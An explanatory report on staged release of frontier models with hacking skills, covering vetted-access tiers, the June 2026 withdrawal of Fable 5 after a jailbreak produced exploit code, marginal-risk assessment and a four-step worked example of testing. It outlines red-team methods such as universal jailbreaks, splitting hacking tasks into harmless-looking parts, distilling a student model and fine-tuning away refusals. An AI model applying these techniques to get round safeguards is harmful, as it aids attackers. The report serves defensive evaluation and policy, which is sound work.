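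| Model | Ordinary customers | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Organisations go through a separate review. After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects. Customers may not resell the access or build it into products for outsiders.

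Identity checks can fail for ordinary technical reasons. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. Even a check that works provides little evidence of what a person intends to do once their identity is confirmed.

Vetting also doesn't help once a thief has a verified customer's credentials, and an API key from a vetted organisation would be worth more than an ordinary one. OpenAI's physical security keys make it much harder to take over an individual's account. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list, so a stolen API key alone won't work from the thief's own computer. A thief who has broken into the customer's network could still use the stolen key. Address lists are cheap and would make sense for every vetted programme.

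Providers can also give customers the results of a dangerous skill without giving them free use of the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes Claude Security, a product that enterprise customers can use to have Mythos 5 scan their code for flaws and suggest patches. This is close to Shevlane's idea of lending a tool for a particular purpose. The remaining risk is that a customer scans someone else's code, which the provider could reduce by asking for proof of ownership.

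Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the more political objection that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need these tools, but Project Glasswing had only roughly 200 places. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may be just as exposed as a large bank, but has less time to apply for access.

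Shevlane anticipated this criticism and replied that open release lets people use a model as they like but gives them no say over how anyone else uses it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. His reply works only if such a body exists. At present, the companies write the criteria and decide on applications.

### Releases that can and can't be undone

A hosted model can be withdrawn from every user at once. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*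 (2026). The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared.

The reason was a jailbreak, found by Amazon researchers, that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. The Commerce Secretary confirmed the change, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

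If Anthropic's tests are right, the order kept very little from attackers. Someone with a copy of Kimi K2.7 could have kept producing the same demonstration throughout, and neither Moonshot nor any government could have stopped them. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, though it named the models so that others could check. It also objected to the process. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so under a transparent law. A security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition.

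The ability to withdraw a model limits the damage from a mistake. Suppose a model is useful to attackers for 18 months after release, and its developer discovers a dangerous skill after two months. If the model is hosted, the developer can withdraw it then and end the public's exposure. Downloaded copies can't be recalled, so an open release exposes the public for all 18 months and, at the same rate of misuse, does nine times as much harm. Hosting has less of an advantage if the developer ignores warnings or loses control of the weights.

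But the June order is also a good argument for open weights. A foreign company that had built its products on Fable 5 lost access overnight because of a dispute it had no part in. With a downloaded model, it could have carried on. Open weights also let a hospital keep patient data on its own machines and let researchers run experiments that no provider would permit. They give people in countries that American companies don't serve a lawful way to use capable AI.

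OpenAI, which publishes some open models and sells closed ones, argues that rules for the most advanced systems shouldn't turn into rules against open weights, noting that most open models compete on cost, control and speed. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI predicts that AI with advanced hacking skills will almost certainly become available worldwide. That prediction is a stronger reason to prepare defenders than to publish such a model today, because even if the skill would have spread in a year anyway, waiting gives defenders that year to fix their software.

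Supporters of openness therefore often ask for an assessment of marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds to what people can already do. If $R$ is the expected harm and $A$ is the set of tools already available to attackers, the marginal risk of releasing model $m$ is

$$\Delta R = R(A \cup \{m\}) - R(A)$$

This is fairer than judging a model by all the harm someone could do with it, since a search engine or an older model may make the same harm possible. It would have been a good test for the June order.

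Two mistakes can make the result too low. The first is counting closed models as already available. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's network tests, but only a small group of vetted organisations could use Mythos 5. For everyone else, the right comparison was with models they could download or jailbreak. The second is resetting the baseline after every release. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that solves 5 percentage points more hacking tasks than the last, each can call its own increase small, although attackers gain 50 percentage points in total. Also comparing each new model with those from a year earlier would show the trend.

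### An example: one model, four kinds of release

Suppose a company has trained a model that, without safeguards, completes a simulated attack on a corporate network in 60 of 100 attempts. The best downloadable model succeeds in 10. The company is considering offering its model in four steps, each of which gives attackers something new and requires further tests.

| Step | What attackers gain | Tests to add | If a problem appears later |
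|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Text access | Expert jailbreaking, long conversations, tasks split into harmless-looking parts | Fix the filter, close accounts |
| Developer API | Automation, standing instructions, tools | Automated search, use of a stolen key, training a student model on the answers | Remove a feature, revoke keys |
| Fine-tuning service | Lasting changes to the model | Harmful examples, secret triggers, harmless data, disguised answers | Delete the tuned models |
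| Open weights | Everything | Refusal removal, prefilling and further training, with no filters | Warn defenders |

For the chat product, the company hires experts who adapt their attacks. They find a universal jailbreak after 40 hours and 3,000 blocked requests. If the company closes accounts after 50 blocked requests, an outsider working the same way would need 60 accounts, so the company also tests whether it can detect that one person controls 60 accounts. It then asks the testers to build a hacking tool from harmless-looking pieces. The first version of the filter misses this, so the company adds a monitor that reviews whole projects. Once the monitor works, the company can reasonably launch the product.

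Attackers can run the same attacks faster through the API, and customers can connect the model to tools. The company runs an automated search and lets its testers use a real customer's key, with permission, to see how soon anyone notices. It also trains a smaller model on the answers that get past the filters. If the smaller model's score rises from 10 attacks in 100 to 25, the company knows that training on these answers can pass on the skill even when the filters work. It might then hide the model's reasoning, set lower limits for new customers and repeat the test before launch.

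At the third step, the company tunes the model on a few harmful examples, and the refusals disappear. The filters still run, but the tuned model can word its answers in ways they don't detect, and it completes 30% of attacks. The company should keep fine-tuning closed for this model and offer it only on a weaker one. It can still give vetted defenders the untuned model with looser filters if they accept monitoring.

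The filters and account limits give no protection once the weights are open. The company removes the refusals and trains the model further on hacking tasks, as a well-funded attacker would, and the score rises to 70. Models that attackers can already download score 10, so the marginal risk is large, and publication can't be reversed. The company should keep the weights closed. If downloadable models reach 65 a year later, the case for release will be much stronger, though the company would have to measure again with the tools available then.

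A company might openly release a smaller version of its model instead of the full one. If the small model fails all ten attempts at the attack, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, the company would need 59 failures in a row. It could accept fewer for a chat product, where it can correct a mistake later, but it can't do that after an open release.

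### Current rules and practice

No current rule follows the whole sequence, but FAR.AI's Minimal Standard covers the first two steps. Version 1.0 lists popular jailbreak techniques that a model should withstand and methods for combining them, and every defence it calls for is already in use at some developer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes that governments require the standard when they buy AI and use it to decide which models to test further. Failing would show that a company hadn't adopted protection its competitors already use, but passing would show much less, because FAR.AI deliberately left out some attacks. The standard would also be of little use for open-weight models, because anyone can remove their safeguards after they pass.

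The US executive order of 2 June 2026, on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, set up a clearinghouse for agencies to handle software vulnerabilities. This helps with the many flaws that models like Mythos find, whatever access people have to the models. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised to give government evaluators early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to work towards a common industry standard, which it describes as voluntary.

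Ten days after the executive order, the government used export controls to restrict Fable 5. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. So a company could test its model with the government before launch, as Anthropic had, and still lose permission to offer it three days later. A published threshold for such restrictions would be more useful to both sides. Anthropic's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks, which is similar to the Frontier Model Forum's, could provide one. Judging by Anthropic's own description, the Amazon jailbreak would have scored low on added capability.

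The EU AI Act comes closest to covering all four steps. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations has the high-impact capabilities that trigger these duties. Its exemptions for open-source models don't apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer who publishes such a model's weights has the same duties. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices fit the Act's code of practice and California's law on frontier AI.

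The Act leaves providers to work out what testing each kind of access requires. A provider could evaluate its model through the chat interface, then add a fine-tuning service that makes the result irrelevant. Regulators could address this by asking for a new assessment whenever a provider gives customers a new way to see or change the model. For open-weight models, they could require tests with the refusals removed, because the duty to reduce risk is hard to fulfil once the weights are public.

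In November, Anthropic held back models at the first step. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause matches the example's recommendation for filters that fail their tests, and it delayed some launches. But Anthropic sets the standard itself and can decide when its classifiers meet it.

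Amodei also suggested a law that would let a federal centre decide when developers must pause. This would take the decision away from companies that lose money by waiting. The law would not affect weights people have already downloaded, and an American law would be unlikely to stop a Chinese developer from publishing more.
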